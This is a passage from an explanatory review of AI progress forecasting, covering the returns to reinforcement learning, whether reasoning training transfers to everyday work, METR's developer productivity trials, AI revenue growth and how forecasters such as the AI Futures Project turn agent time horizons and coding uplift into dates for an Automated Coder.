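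A later OpenAI graph fits this rule, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. The rule also implies that ten times as much reinforcement learning should improve scores about as much as tripling the thinking. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 did need roughly three times as many tokens to match o3.

Ord compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Other researchers had estimated that matching the gain from one such step takes about 1,000 times more thinking. Doubling the orders of magnitude, as before, gives 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning for the same gain.

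At first, companies had used so little reinforcement learning that they could improve models by adding more of it without using much more computing power overall. In the table below, pre-training uses 1 unit of computing power, and by Ord's rule the model improves by about the same amount from each row to the next.

| Cost of reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase over the row above |
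|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached the third row. Ord thought in October that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that one more cheap tenfold increase might be left.

He attributes the poor returns to how little a model can learn from each attempt. From this he derives the widely repeated figure of "one-millionth" in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. This figure concerns information, so it is a different quantity from the millionfold increase above.

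In pre-training, the model gets feedback on every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits of information, but a model late in its training can already predict most of the text, so each token provides about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong check, the model gets at most one bit for an entire attempt, and it averages a full bit only if it succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, the average is 0.47 bits. An attempt at a competition problem takes over 10,000 tokens, so the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent working on a task near the limit of o3's time horizon might write a million tokens, which reduces this to less than a millionth of a bit per token. Pre-training therefore provides a few million times as much information per token, which Ord rounds to a million.

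Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. A check that gives partial credit provides more than one bit. The single bit is also always relevant to the task, while a lot of web text teaches a model nothing useful. A constant handicap, however large, can't explain the shallow slope. If reinforcement learning always needed a million times more compute, its curve would move to the right without getting flatter. The handicap would have to grow during training, which it may do as attempts get longer.

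Epoch AI's reply mainly questions the slopes, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, there are only a few data points, and the graphs describe the first two models of their kind. Developers also had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while it was so cheap. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which a better algorithm had more than twice the slope of the one DeepSeek used. A doubled slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100 and make reinforcement learning as good a use of compute as thinking. The experiment shows that the slope can change, but it used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't establish the slope for current models.

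### Does the training create new ability?

The argument about returns assumes that more training and more thinking are interchangeable ways to improve a model's performance. That assumption is wrong if training lets a model solve problems that it could not have solved before with any amount of thinking.

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University doubted that reinforcement learning gives models reasoning abilities that their base models lack. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), they gave reasoning models and their base models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The reasoning models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. Yue's group concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely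 to use solutions it could already find, while making it find fewer unusual ones.

For example, suppose a base model solves every problem in a set 2% of the time. Given 256 attempts, it will almost certainly solve any given problem at least once. A trained model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 60% however often it tries. For most purposes the trained model is far more useful, because a user of the base model has to work out which of the 256 answers is right, as Minerva's users did in 2022.

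Longer training gave a different result in *ProRL* (2025), for which Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems. On some kinds of puzzle, the trained model succeeded where the base model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weak, and the earlier pattern remained on some mathematics tests. The result therefore seems to depend on how long the training lasts and how familiar the problems are.

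The distinction between teaching a model new skills and making it more reliable matters less on long tasks, because errors compound. At 90% reliability per step, a model completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises that reliability to 99%, the model succeeds 37% of the time. It can now finish a task that was out of reach in practice, even though training may not have taught it how to do any new step.

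According to 80,000 Hours, older models could complete software tasks of up to perhaps ten minutes, and their success rate on longer ones stayed near zero however much thinking time they got. Ord's own chart shows every model's performance levelling off as its budget rises. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that models need long outputs to complete the harder tasks, but says that reinforcement learning made those tasks possible. The newer agents also had better base models, so reinforcement learning doesn't explain all of the improvement. But thinking time alone could not have produced the time horizons of 2026, and a forecast that treats it as the main driver of progress will be too pessimistic about what happens when thinking time stops growing.

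### The limit on reasoning training, checked in 2026

Epoch AI had raised the possibility of a slowdown in training before Ord did, in *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025). It observed that o3 came out four months after o1 with ten times as much reasoning training. No company could continue at that pace for long, because reasoning training is part of total training compute, which was growing only about fourfold a year.

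How long the gains could continue depended on how far reasoning training was below that limit, and the evidence on this was poor. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost $1 million, though DeepSeek's own later figure of $294,000 suggests this estimate was too high. Nvidia had used about 10²³ FLOP for a reasoning model of similar quality, but had first trained it on R1's output. If the gap was less than a thousandfold, tenfold growth every four months would close it within about a year.

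After that, a tenfold increase would take 20 months instead of four, so progress that came only from more reasoning training would slow to a fifth of its earlier pace. Epoch AI also warned that developers might run short of suitable problems, or might need so many trial runs that the real cost would be much higher. But it thought better data and algorithms could keep reasoning models improving after compute growth slowed.

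Judging by Grok 4, at least one company appears to have reached the limit sooner than Epoch AI expected. Since then, growth in total spending on compute has limited how fast reasoning training can grow. According to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, close to the rate Epoch AI had forecast. These totals include running models for customers as well as training, so they are only a rough guide to how fast reasoning training could have grown.

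Progress did not slow to match. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, and METR's time horizon kept growing at its faster rate.

Something other than the amount of reasoning training must therefore have made up the difference. In its February 2026 update, 80,000 Hours suggested that many small improvements combined, including better-chosen training text, more efficient reinforcement learning, and software that uses long reasoning only for questions that need it. Larger base models and AI's own contribution to research may also have helped. Benchmark results don't show how much each of these contributed, so they don't refute Ord's estimate of the gains from reinforcement learning alone. But they are evidence against his suggestion that companies might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence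 because pre-training had stalled and reinforcement learning was near its limit.

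## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to ordinary work?

Gains on checkable tasks have carried over to everyday programming, but much less to work whose results are hard to check. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code did not by itself produce an AI that could organise an event or run a shop. The coding agents that became popular in 2026 probably gained more from training on similar tasks than from general transfer. Sceptics who predicted uneven progress were right, but many expected useful agents to take much longer than they did.

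### The hope of early 2025

When OpenAI's o1 and o3 came out, many people in the industry hoped that training on mathematics and code would also improve models at work that software can't grade. The precedent was instruction training, which had generalised surprisingly well to almost everything users asked for. If reasoning training generalised in the same way, companies would not have to find a way to score that work.

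According to 80,000 Hours, the hope that these gains would carry over to ordinary work had faded by the end of 2025. Reasoning models were much better at mathematics, logic and programming, but they still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company said the lack of transfer had lengthened his timeline, because transfer had been one plausible route to very fast progress. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

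The way models are trained may limit how far these gains carry over to ordinary work. A competition problem contains all the information needed to solve it and has one right answer. Someone organising an event, by contrast, has to find out what the guests want, wait for replies and judge whether a venue is good enough. Training on competition problems gives a model little practice at any of this.

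### Projects that last a week

Some sceptics had expected this kind of trouble before reasoning models existed. In a comment on the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, the software engineer Steve Newman argued that expecting a good coding model to become a good engineer was like expecting a robot that could chisel to become a sculptor. He said that a week-long project would require long-term memory and the ability to try an approach, learn from its failure and change the plan, and that models had neither. He knew of workarounds such as Auto-GPT, but thought they were too rigid for messy situations.

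Newman also questioned the explanation that companies hadn't had time to build products. If that were the only obstacle, someone should have been able to show a model completing one substantial software project under favorable lab conditions.

Kokotajlo agreed that AI would need memory and exploration to become AGI, but thought crude workarounds might be enough after a few years of tinkering. He thought models lost track during long reasoning because nobody had trained them to reason at length. Newman replied that this training would need data, and that no large collection existed of examples of people working through a problem for days. He expected companies to solve this eventually, but probably not by 2027.

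Kokotajlo's view has held up better than Newman's for software. Reinforcement learning reduced the need for human examples, and week-long tasks are now within reach of agents that rely on the kind of external memory Newman distrusted.

But Newman had proposed a stricter test, in which an AI must complete 80% of tasks of a given length, as timed on an engineer who already knows the code. METR's usual measure is easier on both counts, because it requires only a 50% success rate and times outsiders who are new to the code. By METR's comparison, a maintainer could do an outsider's 40-hour week of work in about 2 to 8 hours, so agents may not yet have passed Newman's test for week-long tasks.

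### Reasoning about unfamiliar problems

Memory and tools would be of limited use if models couldn't reason. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024) raised the possibility that language models only extend patterns from their training text and can't do general reasoning, which it defined as careful, step-by-step thinking that also works in novel situations.

Much of the evidence came from a puzzle about rearranging coloured blocks. Larger models solved it more often, but even their scores fell almost to zero when researchers replaced the puzzle's ordinary words with odd or meaningless ones. The logic was unchanged, so a model that understood it should still have been able to solve the puzzle. The test was somewhat unfair, though, because some of the reworded versions would have confused people too. Models also did badly at scheduling meetings and at the ARC grid puzzles.

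A scaffold can store a model's reasoning, check it and prompt the model for more, but it may not supply reasoning the model lacks. The essay suggested that this was probably why Auto-GPT failed. If bigger models didn't solve the problem either, AGI would need at least one more breakthrough, and Aschenbrenner's extrapolation to 2027 would fail. The author considered this an open question and gave a 60% chance that the next generation of models, with Python and a simple loop, would solve 85% of the ARC puzzles.

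Within four months, o1-preview did much better on both the plain and the disguised blocks puzzles. Looking back after 18 months, the author wrote that essentially all the evidence they had found most convincing stopped applying to the best models within those four months. The doubts about scaffolds were still reasonable, because the improvement came from training the model, but the same evidence was little help in predicting how soon that training would arrive.

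### Learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host, Dwarkesh Patel, accepts that models reason but argues that they don't learn from experience. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick clips for his show, and rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. His human editors became extremely good by noticing many small things about what worked. A model can pick up his preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends.

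Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes notes for the next one. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Patel thought written summaries worked best in software, where most of the relevant information is text. Even there, Claude Code sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because its summary had left out the reason for it.

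He concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave a 50% chance that AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and a 50% chance that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

In reply, Kokotajlo roughly agreed about the taxes but expected AI to learn on the job by the end of 2028, because he thought it would by then be speeding up AI research. Greenblatt argued that people also learn by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he considered these differences of degree. He added that the inability to learn on the job was not the main obstacle for most useful tasks. Software agents of the time couldn't match a person who had three hours to work, usually because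 they were bad at acting as agents or got confused.

Greenblatt's last point has held up well. Wiblin reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026) that highly capable coding agents had arrived without any progress on continual learning that he could see. Developers evidently did not need to solve Patel's problem to fix whatever had held agents back on tasks of a few hours.

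In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also argued that AI companies' spending suggested they didn't expect models to learn on the job soon. The companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial spreadsheets, which he thought would be pointless if models were about to pick up such skills at work. This spending is only weak evidence of what the companies expect because, as Patel acknowledged, it can be more efficient to teach a common tool once than to have every copy learn it separately.

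Patel's case is stronger for skills that few workplaces share. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel argues that each lab prepares its slides differently and every job includes many such small tasks, so nobody can build a training programme for all of them.

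### Why two surprises moved Cotra in opposite directions

Around the end of 2024, Cotra described the same gap in a comment on *AI Timelines*. A year earlier, she had begun funding benchmarks with tasks that took experts 15 minutes to a few hours. She had expected agents to master these in 2 to 3 years, but they now seemed likely to need only 1 to 1.5 years.

She had also expected a product that could book flights, reserve tables and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it. She had thought it would come before agents could do programming tasks of more than an hour. No such product had appeared, and she was still getting almost no use out of AI.

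Her forecast depends on how fast agents improve at measurable tasks and how good they must become at those tasks before they can do other work. The benchmark results suggested faster improvement, which brings the date forward, but the missing assistants suggested that agents would need higher benchmark performance before they became generally useful, which pushes it back. For example, if agents had to reach year-long tasks instead of month-long ones, they would need about 3.6 more doublings of the time horizon, which adds about 14 months at four months per doubling.

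Cotra gave more weight to the faster progress than to the absence of widely useful assistants, and her timeline became substantially shorter. She said it would have matched Kokotajlo's if the assistants had also arrived. Kokotajlo gave their absence little weight because he had not expected them until a year or two before superintelligence. He gave more weight to the heavy use of AI for coding inside AI companies.

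Cotra, who now works at METR, was soon surprised again. A month after making forecasts for software engineering on 14 January, she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that they already seemed much too conservative.

### Trials with working programmers

Even in programming, gains on benchmarks didn't guarantee faster work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) tested this with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

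Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each job. Because the jobs were listed before this decision, AI couldn't look productive merely by generating more code or splitting one job into several. The 246 jobs took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

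In August 2025, METR began a larger follow-up with newer tools (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In the table, a negative number means that the work took less time with AI.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast for the first trial | −39% | |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | |
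| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI slowed the developers down in the first trial, though they still thought it had helped. This result fits the benchmarks better than it first seems to, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour might be only 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work, and the jobs in the trial were far longer. The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, but noted that many of these were specific to the setting. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the trial had only 16 developers.

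Taken at face value, the follow-up suggests a modest speedup or none. But METR considers it unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

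The missing tasks could hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight five-hour jobs on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two 20-hour jobs that AI cuts to two hours each. AI reduces the total from 80 hours to 42, a saving of nearly half. If the developer submits only the eight shorter jobs, the measured saving is only 5%. Some developers also worked on other things while an agent ran, which made their time hard to record.

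Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own estimates, and developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Questions about the value of their work produced lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI also greatly speeds up work of little value, such as building an attractive dashboard that a research project hardly needs. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Programmers probably got faster between early 2025 and early 2026, but these studies can't establish by how much.

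### What revenue shows

Revenue is another measure of how useful AI has become. In early 2025, a group of forecasters optimistic about AI expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach an annual rate of $16 billion that year. According to 80,000 Hours, it reached $30 billion, while the group's forecasts of benchmark scores were about right on average. This counts against Patel's remark in December 2025 that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted.

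Sales then grew even faster. Programmers began using coding agents much more after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, had called agents "slop" in October and thought they would need another decade, but he changed his mind within two months. Wiblin reported that by July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for more than $200 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. Patel had expected AI revenue to reach hundreds of billions by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning.

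In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argued that revenue was a better guide than benchmarks. His median estimate of the time until remote work is fully automated was then about 20 years, down from 40 in 2023. He estimated that the world pays people about $20 trillion a year for work they could do remotely, and that Nvidia's revenue would reach that figure in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially.

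But Erdil expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but since 2000 it has doubled at most twice, adjusted for inflation. He therefore gave only a 30% chance of full automation within ten years.

He also argued that AI's advantage shrinks as it takes on work that human brains do well. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at multi-step web research. On this view, automating all remote work would initially take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it. He thought the world might have that much in about 20 years.

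The slowdown hasn't come yet. Over the six months to July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at a pace that would multiply it by eight in a year. If AI revenue is now $200 billion a year and the next doubling takes six months, reaching $20 trillion would take 6.6 doublings, or 3.3 years at a constant pace. If the growth rate instead falls by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil assumed, it would take about 11 years. His method therefore gives an earlier date now than it did in 2025.

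The $20 trillion threshold is also doubtful. As prices fall, AI could do a job for much less than the old wage, so revenue might stay far below $20 trillion even after full automation. Revenue can also grow through uses that replace nobody. It is evidence that customers value AI, but it doesn't measure how many kinds of work AI can do.

### Work that is hard to check

AI's results on messier work are much less impressive. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Newer models may have made that figure out of date, but it came months after coding agents had become popular. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. As of July, AI still struggled to run a business.

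Average success rates can make agents look closer to replacing people than they are. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks at a model's 50% time horizon, the model always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. Extra attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so an employer who needs all the tasks done still needs a person.

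No benchmark measures whole jobs well. OpenAI's GDPval, one of the most careful attempts, uses realistic tasks prepared by hundreds of experts. But Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that using benchmarks to predict when AI will do people's jobs is fundamentally flawed.

In early 2025, Newman wrote *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, which includes a scenario with the slowest progress he could argue for.

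| Newman's slow scenario | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Problems that take people more than a few hours prove especially difficult | Agents can finish week-long software tasks |
| Agents give mostly poor results in 2025, and people are still promising the "Year of the Agent" well after 2030 | Coding agents spread quickly from the end of 2025 |
| Investment may slow for a time | Companies were on course to invest perhaps $600 billion in AI in 2026 |
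| Gains are limited to self-contained tasks with clear answers | Everyday programming has benefited, but messy work lags far behind |

His fast scenario has not fully come true either. It required agents that people used for a wide range of consumer and workplace tasks, and about one major breakthrough a year, preferably including one that let models learn continuously.

### Transfer or practice?

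Most of the evidence suggests that agents improved through practice on similar tasks. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours argued that if Claude Opus 4.5 proved able to work independently, it would be because Anthropic had trained it on tasks that required independent work. Wiblin says coding agents were the companies' top priority for reinforcement learning. He also reports that the best predictor of where AI improves fastest seems to be how often a task gives feedback on whether the work is succeeding, which programming does frequently.

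Still, models don't just repeat what they practised. OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of a 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane can't have been in the training data. The disguised blocks puzzles and the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 also required models to apply skills in new settings. But all of these tasks have clear rules or checkable answers. They show that skills transfer to new checkable problems, but they don't establish that skills transfer to work such as managing a café.

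Companies can narrow the gap by making more kinds of work checkable. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge as saying that companies spend billions of dollars on doctors and other experts to write questions and example answers. This approach favours well-paid work that many employers do in similar ways, so a single lab's method of preparing slides would come last. Software work could therefore be almost fully automated years before 99% of remote jobs are.

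In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of the year AI would have a time horizon of years to decades on programming tasks that were easy and cheap to check and needed little original thinking. Those conditions matter because an agent gets constant feedback while writing a large program with a complete set of tests, but may get none for weeks on a vague request from a customer.

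The remaining work may require a new method, such as a way for models to learn on the job. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that this wouldn't necessarily make AGI distant, because the missing idea might be small. It lists the transformer in 2017, chatbot training in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024 among the major advances that led to current models. If learning on the job needs an advance of similar size, it could arrive within a few years. In December 2025, Patel estimated that learning at a human level would take another five to ten years, with weaker versions much sooner.

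## How have forecasts turned agent progress into dates since 2025?

Since 2025, forecasters have mostly dated AI milestones by extending a measured trend in what agents can do to the level they think is enough for each milestone. The trend comes from data, but forecasters choose that level and the shape of the curve largely by judgement, so a forecast can move by years on little new evidence. Most dates moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier by a year or more in one step because of evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

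### From time horizons to an Automated Coder

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025) described a scenario in which a company automates all its coding and then builds superintelligence, both during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later because their forecasts had a long tail of later dates.

The story came with a statistical model that forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. One version of the model extended METR's time horizons as follows.

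1. Start from the length of task that the best agents complete 80% of the time.
2. Choose the length at which an AI could replace a company's programmers.
3. Count the doublings between the two.
4. Multiply by the time each doubling takes, allowing for later doublings to come faster and for AI to speed up research along the way.

Another version started from a benchmark of machine-learning research and added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work. The two versions gave Lifland medians of 2027 and 2028. He set his own median at 2030 because he thought the model might be wrong in ways he hadn't noticed.

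Only the starting horizon in this method is entirely measured. The doubling time is partly measured, but forecasters have to decide which models to fit and whether the recent pace will last. They also have to judge what horizon is required and whether doublings will get shorter.

The forecast date depends heavily on whether doublings are assumed to speed up. In early 2026, the best 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. If an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, that is 10.7 doublings away. At four months per doubling, agents would reach it in 43 months, in September 2029. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, as the AI 2027 model allowed, they would reach it in 27 months, in May 2028.

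If doubling times keep shrinking at this rate, they add up to a finite total, so the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon could make sense, because an AI at least as good as people at every skill a project needs would not fall behind them at any project length. But a few years of data aren't enough to tell whether doubling times are already shrinking this way.

In December 2025, the project replaced this method with the AI Futures Model, which relates the time horizon to effective compute rather than to calendar time. The time horizon required for an Automated Coder determines how much effective compute it needs, and the model projects when a company will have that much, given growth in computing power, research staff and help from AI. After that point, it simulates how AI takes over "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and how much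 progress speeds up.

The new model gave later dates mostly because it assumed less help from AI before coding is fully automated. In the old model, AI was already speeding up research noticeably in 2025, which brought better AI sooner, and that better AI sped up research further. The new model weakened this early loop, which delayed the later stages. Lifland's median was December 2028 with his version of the old model and 2032 with the new one.

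### Longer forecasts in 2025

Other forecasts had moved later in the meantime. The Metaculus date for strong AGI moved back by more than two years during 2025. Lifland's median for "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", meaning AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, went from 2031 in April to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. He attributed the July change to corrections to the AI 2027 model and to METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down. The November change came from early results of the AI Futures Model.

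In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce a jump in 2025, perhaps to a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was less than half that long. Progress had still sped up, but without a jump. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically.

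Greenblatt therefore lowered his probabilities for the earliest dates. He thought AI was unlikely to reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and that even an AI with that horizon probably wouldn't automate all AI research in the time left. Most scenarios with full automation before 2028 now seemed to him to require a breakthrough that departed from the trend.

His reasoning shows how fast progress can still lengthen a forecast. A doubling time of 135 days is a third shorter than the historical one, and extrapolating it would make most milestones arrive earlier. But a forecaster who had already assigned some probability to an even shorter doubling time has to lower that probability.

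### Shorter forecasts in early 2026

The AI Futures Project reversed direction within months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave several reasons:

- METR's revised task set showed a faster trend, and newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, stayed on it.
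- Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

They also noted that Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release and that some company researchers they respected still expected automated research even sooner than they did.

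Kokotajlo's two input changes can be compared by extending the trend from early 2026 at a constant pace. This gives later dates than his actual forecasts because his model also allows doubling times to shorten.

| 80% horizon needed | Doubling time | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 5.6 years |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | 4.9 years |
| 3 years | 4 months | 4.1 years |
| 1 year | 4 months | 3.6 years |

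The faster doubling time alone moves the forecast about a year and a half earlier, and the lower requirement alone moves it about nine months earlier, so most of the revision was based on data. The lower requirement is harder to defend because it is based on an impression of one model.

In 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 to just under 30%, higher than before he cut it in 2025. Agents had done much better than he expected on very large programming tasks that are easy to check.

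### Extrapolating uplift

By August, the project had become dissatisfied with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They prefer coding uplift because it is easier to estimate how high uplift would be once engineers were no longer needed.

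An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part to extrapolate is uplift minus 1. If it grows exponentially, then

time remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

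| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The requirement is a guess, but it matters least. The present uplift and its doubling time matter more, and both are hard to measure. Kokotajlo estimates the present uplift at 2, a compromise between two results. METR's follow-up trial with programmers found 1.04 to 1.2 but probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, while Anthropic's staff reported 4 in a survey.

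The doubling time relies heavily on surveys of Anthropic's staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months, which implies that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then settled on 5 months, partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

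The two surveys are not really comparable because, according to a footnote by the AI Futures Project, the 1.25 is a median among staff chosen from the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4 is a geometric mean from the later survey. In a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) found that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence. METR criticised the sample size and Anthropic's framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier finding that people are bad at judging their speedup.

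The project also extrapolated revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Kokotajlo got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and revenue. This gave him some confidence, since he had chosen the inputs without working out the results. But he chose all the inputs himself and already had a settled view of the future, and Lifland and colleagues concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

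These are the project's August forecasts for an Automated Coder, after each forecaster had adjusted the model's output.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters nearly agree on the earliest plausible date, but their latest dates are 40 years apart. The forecasts have long tails partly because the project expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, so each further step would take longer if an Automated Coder hasn't arrived by the early 2030s. The forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as is technically possible.

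### When AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters care so much about coding because AI research consists largely of it. Agents that write and run experiments help a company build a better model, which runs the next experiments faster, and the cycle repeats. A skill useful mainly to AI companies could therefore bring forward every later milestone, including those unrelated to programming.

The size of the effect depends on whether the speedup keeps growing. The table compares a constant speedup of 1.7 with one that starts at 1.7 and doubles every year. The doubling rate is invented.

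| Distance to the milestone at the old pace | Constant speedup | Growing speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 months | 6 months |
| 2 years | 14 months | 10 months |
| 5 years | 35 months | 19 months |
| 10 years | 71 months | 28 months |

A growing speedup brings a milestone ten years away forward by three and a half years more than a constant speedup would, but it hardly changes the date of a milestone one year away. This is why people who agree about the next few months of coding agents can still disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive.

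Faster engineers don't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power. Greenblatt has proposed a simple formula for this, which Karthik Tadepalli, a critic of the recent forecasts, uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026):

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone speeds up software progress by 46%, and doubling research compute alone speeds it up by 37%. To make software progress 1.7 times as fast without more compute, a company would need 2.6 times as much effective labour. Overall AI progress would speed up by less, because part of that progress comes from larger training runs.

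### METR's assessment of Anthropic

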